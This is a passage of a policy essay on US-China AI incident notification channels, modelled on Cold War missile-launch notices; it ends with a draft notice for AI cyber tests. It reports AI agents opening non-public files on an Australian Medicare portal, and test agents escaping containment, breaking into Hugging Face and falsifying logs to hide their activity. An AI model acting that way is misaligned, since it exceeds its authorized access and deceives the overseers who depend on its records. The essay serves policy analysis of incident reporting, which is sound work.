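Fourteen cases are too few to isolate a cause, especially since ten involve Russia and several of those come from the same dispute. The arrangements that lasted also tend to have several advantages at once. A clearer test would be a US-Russian notice that had its own binding agreement and a working channel but benefited only the receiver. If Russia had kept sending such a notice after 2023, the separate agreement would look like the stronger explanation. The Indus Waters Treaty is the closest case and counts against that explanation, but it divides rivers rather than providing warnings.

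Some of the outcomes are also uncertain because governments keep the notices confidential. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, claims that Washington is typically "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, Russia could have skipped more notices than the public record suggests. The claim is too broad to settle the matter, since the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating New START in January 2023, but it is another reason not to treat American silence as proof that Russia sent every notice.

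The values of s and p are even less certain, because the only evidence for them is what governments did and how they explained it. Anyone who already knows that Russia kept its launch notices can choose values that produce that result, and other values could make almost any disclosure pass or fail. The model is most useful when an analyst estimates the values before a government chooses. It would predict, for example, that Russia is more likely to drop a notice that Washington also receives by another route than one it receives by no other route. If Russia stopped all launch notices while still testing long-range missiles, that would be strong evidence against a large benefit to the sender, unless the political gain had also risen sharply.

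In the model, each government is also a single decision-maker with fixed interests. Jane Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible and affect how much verification an agreement contains. The same uncertainty could change what a leader gains by ending an old arrangement, even if the danger of a false alarm stayed the same.

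### Conditions for survival

The cases support these conditions to different degrees. None guarantees that a notice will survive.

- The notice can go out through existing staff and channels, without a new building or regular renegotiation. Support is strong. Both projects of 2000 waited for a center that never opened, and the exchange of telemetry lapsed when Russia refused to meet.
- The sender is safer because the rival received the notice, even if the rival sends nothing back. Support is fairly strong. The Oreshnik notice and the restored Syria line are the best evidence for it, and the BrahMos accident is the main exception.
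- No other channel already gives the same warning to the state that most needs it. Support is moderate and comes mainly from Russia's decision in 2008.
- The notice reveals little that the rival could use or would not soon find out. Support is moderate. Movement notices revealed little individually and still stopped.
- The notice has its own agreement, so a government can suspend a larger treaty without ending it. Support is moderate, because most notices with their own agreement also benefited the sender.
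- The notice announces a planned event and does not admit a mistake. Support is limited. It rests mainly on the BrahMos accident, and the two navies' agreement to report incidents at sea has lasted.
- The sender gets public credit for giving notice. Support is weak for Russia and somewhat better for China.

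## AI notifications that exist in 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents. Neither government has published a definition of an incident or named the office that would send the notifications. This is the current AI arrangement most similar to the US-Russian exchange of launch notices, but it would carry accident reports, which governments have found harder to send than notices of planned events. The European Union and California already require AI companies to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027, but those reports go to domestic authorities.

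### What Washington and Beijing announced

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent revealed the plan on CNBC before Trump and Xi met in Washington. He said both sides had agreed to open an "incident line" for AI safety incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen about two months later (ifeng, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and each government instead published its own summary.

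ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet of 25 September and the Chinese State Council's text, published a day later. The fact sheet announces "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese text uses "AI incidents". Both also announce a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China expected it "in November 2026".

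SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Trump uses the name for AI in general, so the difference between these statements probably doesn't change which incidents the channel covers. The lack of a joint text matters more, because if Washington and Beijing disagree about whether an incident called for a message, neither can point to published wording that both accepted. In 1988, by contrast, the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed one document that defined the launches it covered.

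Trump has set limits on what he will share. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that he wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is". Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was well ahead of China and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about technology, and a short warning need not reveal any. But a rival would learn something about an AI agent and its controls from a detailed account of how the agent got past them. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its durability will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

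### What might trigger a message

Specialists have suggested different thresholds for notification. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent opened a few files on a Chinese government server and damaged nothing, a message would be due under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

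Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to announce its own attack. But it might report that criminals were using one of its country's models, or deny responsibility for an attack that appeared to come from its territory. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly critical infrastructure, should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

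Bessent gave slightly more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. If the paraphrase is accurate, he described a channel that governments may use but don't have to. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents went further by requiring immediate reports.

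Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what China and the United States still had to settle in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should follow if a government fails to report. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to discuss the specifics in November.

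Yuyuan Tantian also argues that without reports nobody can build up a record of cases and learn how the risks develop. This purpose differs from preventing an accident from looking like an attack. A government that explains an intrusion protects itself from retaliation, but one that describes an accident in its own laboratory admits a failure and mostly helps the other side learn from it. New START's movement notices, which also mainly helped the receiver, have ended.

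### Who would send and receive it

Neither government has said which offices the channel will link. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, told AFP that the real questions about it included "who sits at each end" and what counts as an incident (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Triolo expected the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

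Economic officials have led the talks so far. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing of 24 September carried in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The ministry said that follow-up work would also go through the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators can agree on the terms of a channel, but judging at any hour whether an agent has escaped its developer's control is a job for permanent staff like those at the US-Russian risk reduction centers.

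The link to trade also exposes the dialogue to disputes unrelated to accidents. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. If trade talks broke down before the two sides agreed on a threshold and named the offices, the channel might never open. A working channel with its own staff would be less exposed to these disputes.

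The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the summit. The public texts do not connect that memorandum with the AI channel. A new line would not guarantee an answer in a crisis, since many attempts to use the existing US-China hotlines have failed.

### The Shenzhen summit and the November exchange

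Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's official summary promised more cooperation on AI. Public accounts of the meeting do not specify a trigger, deadline or office for the incident channel.

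The most specific new commitment concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said the same day that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes the phrase without further detail. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement on military decisions.

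That promise does not require either government to tell the other anything. It would also be much harder to check than a launch notice, because satellites can't show whether a Chinese officer or a computer chose a target.

It is unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments could count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. But *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, says that both sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November. A photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Neither government is known to have announced a result or sent a message through the incident channel.

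Expectations were low. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country saw the risks. Other specialists thought an initial exchange of information about recent incidents would be enough to show that both governments were serious.

### An OpenAI agent on an Australian government portal

The governments already had recent incidents to discuss. In one, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. At a hearing on 6 October, the company called its response "not good enough".

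OpenAI could not have notified Australia for at least six weeks, because it did not know what its agent had done. Unlike a state planning a missile test, the developer of an AI agent may learn of the event only after the damage is done, and perhaps after the victim does. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers the incident does not shorten the time before discovery, which only better monitoring of the agents would reduce.

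OpenAI told the government between 10 and 40 days after it found out, depending on when in August that was. These dates don't show whether it spent the time investigating or deciding what to disclose. India, by comparison, acknowledged the 2022 BrahMos accident after two days.

Australia is a close American ally and was unlikely to treat the intrusion as an attack by the United States, but China might well see a similar intrusion that way. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted by The Straits Times, that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". If an American company's agents got into Chinese infrastructure by accident, Washington would have a strong interest in explaining this quickly, but it would first have to learn of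 the accident from the company. Beijing would also have reason to doubt the explanation, because a government caught in a deliberate intrusion might also call it an accident.

In another case, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. The agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. Such concealment can delay any notice that relies on the developer's records.

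### What companies must report at home

Triolo told VOA that before the two governments could agree on when to notify each other, both would need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Some American states have parts of such a system, and the EU has its own.

The EU's AI Act includes a duty that resembles advance notice. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. If a company learns on 1 March that a training run lasting until June will exceed the threshold, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, while the model is still in training.

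The 1988 agreement requires notice before a launch, so a notice that arrives afterwards is always a violation. The EU deadline runs from the day the developer knows that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, so a company that finds out only when the model crosses may lawfully notify the Commission after training has ended. The notice doesn't have to include a release date.

The other main duties concern accidents and risk assessments. The table lists them with the EU threshold notice.

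| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | A general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the 10²⁵ threshold | Without delay, and within two weeks of meeting it or learning that it will | European Commission | Advance notice, if the company knows before training ends |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Accident report |
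| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery | California Office of Emergency Services | Accident report |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Accident report |
| California, SB 53 | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California Office of Emergency Services | Regular risk summary |
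| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Accident report |

A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Signatories promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within 10 for a death and within 15 for other serious harm.

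These laws would have covered the Medicare incident poorly. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes injury or death caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that opens files it shouldn't see doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions, so OpenAI probably had no duty to tell even its home state. New York's law had not yet taken effect. If the portal had belonged to an EU country, the breach might have counted as a serious incident, particularly if the files contained personal data. OpenAI's delay of at least ten days would then have exceeded the code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

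None of the recipients in the table is a rival government. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, which China can read, but it doesn't show when a company will train or release its next model. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, though it must first consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. No published rule would then require the federal government to warn China.

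## Which AI notifications could be built this way

Advance notice of cyber tests by AI agents comes closest to a launch notification. A developer plans such a test, so it knows the dates and internet addresses beforehand, and an agent that escapes can be mistaken for an attack by the developer's government. Most published proposals instead cover reports of accidents that have already happened. These reports could be more useful than advance notices, but governments are less likely to send them. Inspections of data centers and notices of training runs would mostly help the other side, so they would probably stop early in a crisis.

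### What specialists have proposed

The earliest of these proposals concerned military systems. Horowitz and Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021), from a Washington think tank, recommended an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States could tell each other about deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas and use a hotline if something went wrong. If China had notified the United States before sending an uncrewed patrol boat into waters where American warships were operating, the American officers would know what the boat was and whom to call if it behaved strangely. A proposal in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, gives a similar example, in which an American drone malfunctions in the South China Sea and Washington wants to tell the Chinese military that the drone's behavior is unintended.

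Such notices would be much like launch notifications, because the other side can see a boat or an aircraft even though it can't read the software. But Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that incidents between American and Chinese forces at sea and in the air have continued despite agreements in 1998 and 2014.

Civilian AI models came into the discussion later. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI held with a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants suggested measures including hotlines and the sharing of incidents and test results. They could not settle what would count as an incident, or what incentive anyone would have to share one.

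Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, proposed the channel most like the one the two governments have since announced. Writing after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they called for a voluntary channel between civilian agencies for malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties. They noted that the existing US-China defense telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, which is far too slow for responding to an AI agent loose on a network. They suggested that the State Department could lead on the American side because it already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. They also wanted the two sides to use the channel for routine exchanges so that it would work in an emergency.

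*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes adding regular meetings to agree on definitions and to review incidents afterwards. There is also some interest in China, where CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, lists measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents among the possible first steps for the two governments.

Some people who have negotiated with China are less hopeful. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials to rate twelve topics for an official AI dialogue. They gave only two a better-than-even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Six people involved in unofficial AI talks were more optimistic about almost every topic. Kimmel, a former diplomat, found most respondents through professional contacts, so the poll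 shows little more than how skeptical some experienced negotiators are.

### Advance notice of cyber tests

A developer may test how well an AI agent can hack by telling it to break into a practice network that is supposed to be isolated from the internet. If the isolation fails, the agent may attack real computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A Chinese network operator who traced such an attack to an American company could easily mistake it for an American intelligence operation.

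An advance notice would give the dates of the test, the internet addresses the agents would work from, the addresses they were allowed to attack, and a contact. The first three correspond to the date, launch area and impact area in a launch notification. The United States would benefit from sending the notice even if China sent none, because China would be less likely to retaliate for an accident and would know whom to call to have the agents stopped.

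The notice would reveal little, since it need not name the company, the model or the task. It would also be less embarrassing than an accident report, because nothing would have gone wrong yet. China couldn't see a test that stayed inside the practice network, but it wouldn't need to, because the notice would matter only if traffic from the test reached a Chinese network. That network's operator could then compare the traffic with the listed addresses.

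This comparison would be less reliable than the one a missile warning crew makes. A satellite detects the heat of a launch within minutes, but an intruder can stay hidden in a network for weeks. Cyber tests could also be far more frequent than missile tests. If developers ran them every week, some notice would always be in force, and the dates alone would not help explain an intrusion. The two governments would need to limit the notices to the most capable models or the largest tests.

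### Immediate notice that an agent has escaped

An escaped agent creates a real danger of misunderstanding, and a quick message after the escape could do more good than any advance notice. It would list the addresses the agent was using, the systems it had reached, and the steps the developer was taking to stop it. Washington would have a strong interest in explaining the intrusion if China had already discovered it. Otherwise, the message would reveal a weakness in Chinese defenses and a failure that might have stayed secret. India took two days to acknowledge its accidental BrahMos launch even though Pakistan could see the missile, so a government might wait longer to disclose an intrusion that nobody else had noticed.

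A strict rule could leave officials less room to hesitate. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose that loss of developer control should trigger an international response before anyone has confirmed harm. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. But someone would still have to decide whether the developer had lost control. When Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, a case of an autonomous agent pursuing the wrong aims reached only the "alert" level, which calls for sharing information but not a coordinated response.

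Most existing legal definitions of an incident are based on harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. If a developer caught an escaped agent before it did any damage, EU law might therefore not require a report that a government could pass on.

The first message would be easier to send if it contained only the addresses, the time and a contact. The developer could explain what had gone wrong once its engineers knew. Sending the message would still be embarrassing, but officials would no longer have a reason to wait for the investigation.

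Beijing might not believe the message. No satellite can confirm that an escape was an accident, and lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence, according to another Lawfare article. The best answer is to include something Beijing can check. If Washington said that all traffic from the listed addresses would stop by 15:00, Chinese engineers could see whether it did. But no notice can rule out that a government halted a deliberate attack on schedule and called it an accident.

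### Notice of stolen model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. A theft notice would include the model's name, what it can do and whether copies are spreading.

Both governments have some interest in the subject. According to Elmgren and Koh, Bessent said after the May summit that the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Gomez and colleagues would have any theft of weights automatically trigger an international response. They criticize California's law for counting a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may know that someone has copied the weights but have no way of knowing what the thief does with them.

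A government would gain little at first from reporting the theft of an AI model. China usually couldn't detect a theft from an American company's computers, so the US government could keep it secret. By sending a notice, it would reveal poor security and let Chinese intelligence know that someone might have a valuable model for sale. If it suspected China of the theft, the notice would also let China know that the theft had been discovered.

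The situation changes if the thieves publish the weights online. The secret is then out, both countries may have to defend the same software, and Washington would not want Beijing to blame it for attacks that criminals carry out with the model. A duty to notify might therefore last if it covered only weights that are already public, but probably not if it covered every theft.

### Notices of training runs and model releases

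A notice of a large training run would look much like a launch notification. It could give the starting date, the amount of computing and perhaps the data center. The developer knows the date and roughly how much computing the run will need. The EU already uses a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

A training run doesn't look like an attack. It uses electricity and keeps processors busy, like other work in a data center. If Washington announced a training run, it wouldn't prevent a false alarm, and Beijing would learn when to expect the next American model. Satellites can show that a large data center exists, but they can't reliably show what it is computing.

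News that a rival had started its largest training run yet could increase a government's fear as easily as calm it. This makes the best argument for regular training notices inadequate, since that argument is that they would calm a government that might otherwise fear a secret breakthrough enough to consider sabotage. Training notices would depend on each side wanting the other's, as New START's movement notices did. That shared interest may be missing, since Kimmel warns that China may see proposals to declare computing power as a covert way to contain its rise.

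The notices would have a clearer purpose under a treaty that limited training, because each side could compare them with the limit. According to The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Such a treaty could also discourage accident reports. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses using the absence of AI incidents as weak evidence that the parties could relax their limits. A government that wanted the limits relaxed would then have a reason to hide accidents. This is one argument for keeping incident notices in a separate agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with launch notifications.

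Companies normally announce new models, so a notice of a frontier model's release would add only a few days' warning. A few days could still matter if the model was good at finding flaws in software. Elmgren and Koh report that Mythos, which the American company Anthropic released to a limited group, worried Chinese specialists and seems to have pushed the Trump administration towards closer oversight. With some warning, China could repair important systems before criminals obtained such a model.

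The sender would gain much less, and would give a rival's companies early news of a commercial launch. Both countries would benefit if the notice also included fixes for flaws that the model had found in open-source software. Sharing these is close to one of the two topics that Kimmel's former officials thought feasible. The notice would have to include the fixes because a list of unrepaired flaws would show the rival's hackers where to break in.

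### Safety test results and data center inspections

Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This would mean sharing methods, but not necessarily results. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also favors a modest exchange of technical practices, and would keep access to American models off the agenda. Even sharing methods carries some risk, because a rival that learns to test its military AI better may end up with more effective weapons, as Horowitz and Scharre point out.

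A notification that included results would reveal more. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall and colleagues, compares the risks of working with a rival in four areas of safety research. It warns that testing whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involves sensitive information that could leak to the rival.

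The receiver would also struggle to check the results. Shoker and colleagues note that outsiders often can't test the same version of a model as the developer, and that adversaries may exaggerate or understate what their models can do. Sharing results doesn't prevent false alarms. It may earn a government some credit for openness, but developers already publish many results.

Data center inspections would reveal the most. Foreign inspectors would count the chips and examine records of what the chips had been running, which they couldn't learn from outside. But the same building might hold model weights, customers' files and government work, so the host would have good reason to refuse even if it was hiding no violation. Russia had a similar reason in 2023 to keep American inspectors out of bases that Ukraine was attacking. Without a treaty limiting AI, the inspectors would also have no rules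 to check compliance with.

### How the candidates compare

The table ranks the candidates by how likely each would be to survive a break in relations between the two governments. The entries are judgements, since none of these arrangements has a track record yet.

| Rank | Candidate | Sender's benefit | What it reveals | Could the rival see the event anyway? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
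| 1 | Advance notice of cyber tests | High if an agent escapes | Dates and test addresses | Only if traffic reaches its networks | Closest to a launch notification |
| 2 | Immediate notice of an escaped agent | High if the rival has noticed or soon will | A failure of control | Often, but perhaps not who is responsible | Very useful, but likely to come late |
| 3 | Notice of a model release | Low | A commercial launch date | Yes, on the day of a public release | Easy, with limited value |
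| 4 | Notice of stolen weights | Low until the weights spread | A failure of security | Usually not | Promising only for weights already public |
| 5 | Safety test results | Low | Capabilities and possibly dangerous knowledge | Only what developers publish | Start with methods |
| 6 | Notice of a training run | Almost none | The pace of development | Not reliably | Needs a treaty that limits training |
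| 7 | Data center inspections | Low | Weights, customers' files and other work on site | The building, but not the work inside | Least likely to survive |

The notice of an escaped agent ranks second because the BrahMos accident suggests that a government may fail to send such a message when it is most needed. It might rank first if the only goal were to prevent a crisis. The first two candidates would work better together, because an official who has already announced a test has less to explain if an agent escapes from it.

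### A draft notice for cyber tests

The example below uses the 24 hours' notice and four-day window from the 1988 agreement. The dates match the attack on Hugging Face, but all the other values and the office names are invented.

> **From:** AI Notification Office, Washington
> **To:** AI Notification Office, Beijing
> **Sent:** 9 July, 14:00 UTC
> **Subject:** Planned cyber test of AI agents
> **Planned start:** 11 July
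> **Agents will work from:** 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255
> **Agents may attack:** 198.51.100.0 to 198.51.100.255, a practice network
> **All other networks:** no access authorized
> **Contact at any hour:** duty officer, who can have the test stopped

Each of the two ranges contains 256 internet addresses. If a Chinese hospital found an intruder on 12 July and traced the connection to 192.0.2.40, officials in Beijing could match that address to the notice and call the duty officer. If the connection came from an address outside the first range, the notice would not explain the attack, and the officials would have as much reason for alarm as before.

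The notice would expire at the end of 14 July, so a test that ran longer would need another. The line about other networks makes clear that the notice is not a request for permission to enter China's computers.

The 1988 agreement does not require a contact for each launch. But in a notification about an intrusion by AI agents, the contact is one of the most useful parts, because the developer may be able to shut the agents down while the intrusion is still going on.

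### What the notice could have done in June and July 2026

OpenAI planned the July test but not the break-in at Hugging Face. If a rule had required notice only of tests that "might reach foreign networks", the company could have decided that its agents were safely contained and sent nothing. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents leaves governments similar room to avoid giving notice. A better rule would cover every test in which agents above a certain level of ability try to break into computers, however well contained the developer thinks the agents are.

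If the test began on the first day of the attack, a notice under that rule would have been in force from 11 to 14 July. It would not have contained the agents. A notice to Beijing also would not have helped Hugging Face, an American company, unless Washington had also sent it to US companies.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, the notice could have led Chinese investigators to suspect the test as soon as they traced traffic to a listed address. Washington could then have asked OpenAI to look for escaped agents straight away. In the real attack, OpenAI needed nine days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. The notice would have been much less useful if the agents had attacked from other computers they had taken over, because the addresses would not have matched.

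The June intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal is a harder case. The rule would have required a notice only if the OpenAI agent had been taking part in a cyber test at the time. Extending the rule to every agent with internet access would put notices in force all the time, so they would do little to help explain any particular intrusion. For a notice to help, Australia would also have needed to receive it and detect the intrusion.

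A duty to send an immediate notice could have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government after the company discovered the intrusion in August, but it would not have helped before then.

### Whether a notice would help spies or hide an attack

A rival's intelligence services could use a notice to watch a test, just as China may fear that American intelligence would use launch notices to watch its missiles. They could try to break into the listed addresses, or set up decoy computers nearby to record how an escaped agent attacks. A developer could reduce this risk by using addresses reserved for tests and changing them each time. Even so, a long series of notices would show how often American companies test their agents. The governments could limit this disclosure by announcing only the largest tests and keeping the notices confidential, but they couldn't avoid it entirely.

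A government could also announce a test, attack from the listed addresses and then claim that an agent had escaped. China could defend itself by blocking those addresses for four days. It would lose almost nothing, since nobody would be using them for ordinary traffic, and the block would also stop an agent that escaped by accident and tried to reach China directly. If the attack came from any other address, the government couldn't use the notice to explain it.

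The defense would fail if the attackers used other computers and later claimed that an escaped agent had taken them over. Beijing would have no sure way to tell whether the claim was true, and nothing in the draft solves this problem. The two governments could agree that a notice never excuses damage and that the sender must help investigate, but a government that had lied about the test could also lie to the investigators.

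### Companies would have to tell their governments first

The US military launches its own test missiles, so the government knows about each one in advance, but it may not know about a private company's cyber test. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September does not require them to report to regulators either. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

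The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share responsibility for AI. According to Lee and Hedlin, many of the most technically experienced people work at research institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without capable agencies, support from the two leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process".

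Advance notices would be easier for these agencies to handle than accident reports. The company would fill in the dates and addresses before the test, and an official would forward them. Nobody would have to judge how serious an incident was. But to give China 24 hours' notice, the US government would need the information earlier, perhaps 48 hours before the test.

Other industries already report to the government this quickly. American nuclear power plants must report incidents to their regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). The paper proposes that AI developers quickly notify a government agency when they discover an incident, and that the agency then help contain it. California gives AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents.

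Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that the governments should set up a voluntary channel without waiting for it to improve. That makes sense if notices are optional, but a duty to announce every major cyber test would require better reporting first, because the US government can't promise notices of tests it doesn't know about. Congress could require developers to report these tests by law. It would be quicker for the government to add a reporting clause to the agreements that, according to Elmgren and Koh, already let a federal center test new models from the major American developers.

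No law or contract can make a company report an escape it hasn't noticed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, notes that the EU's code of practice recognizes that developers can't rely only on reconstructing an incident afterwards, so they need to keep records while the agent is working. Because OpenAI's agents reportedly falsified logs during the July attack, developers would also have to store those records where the agents can't change them.
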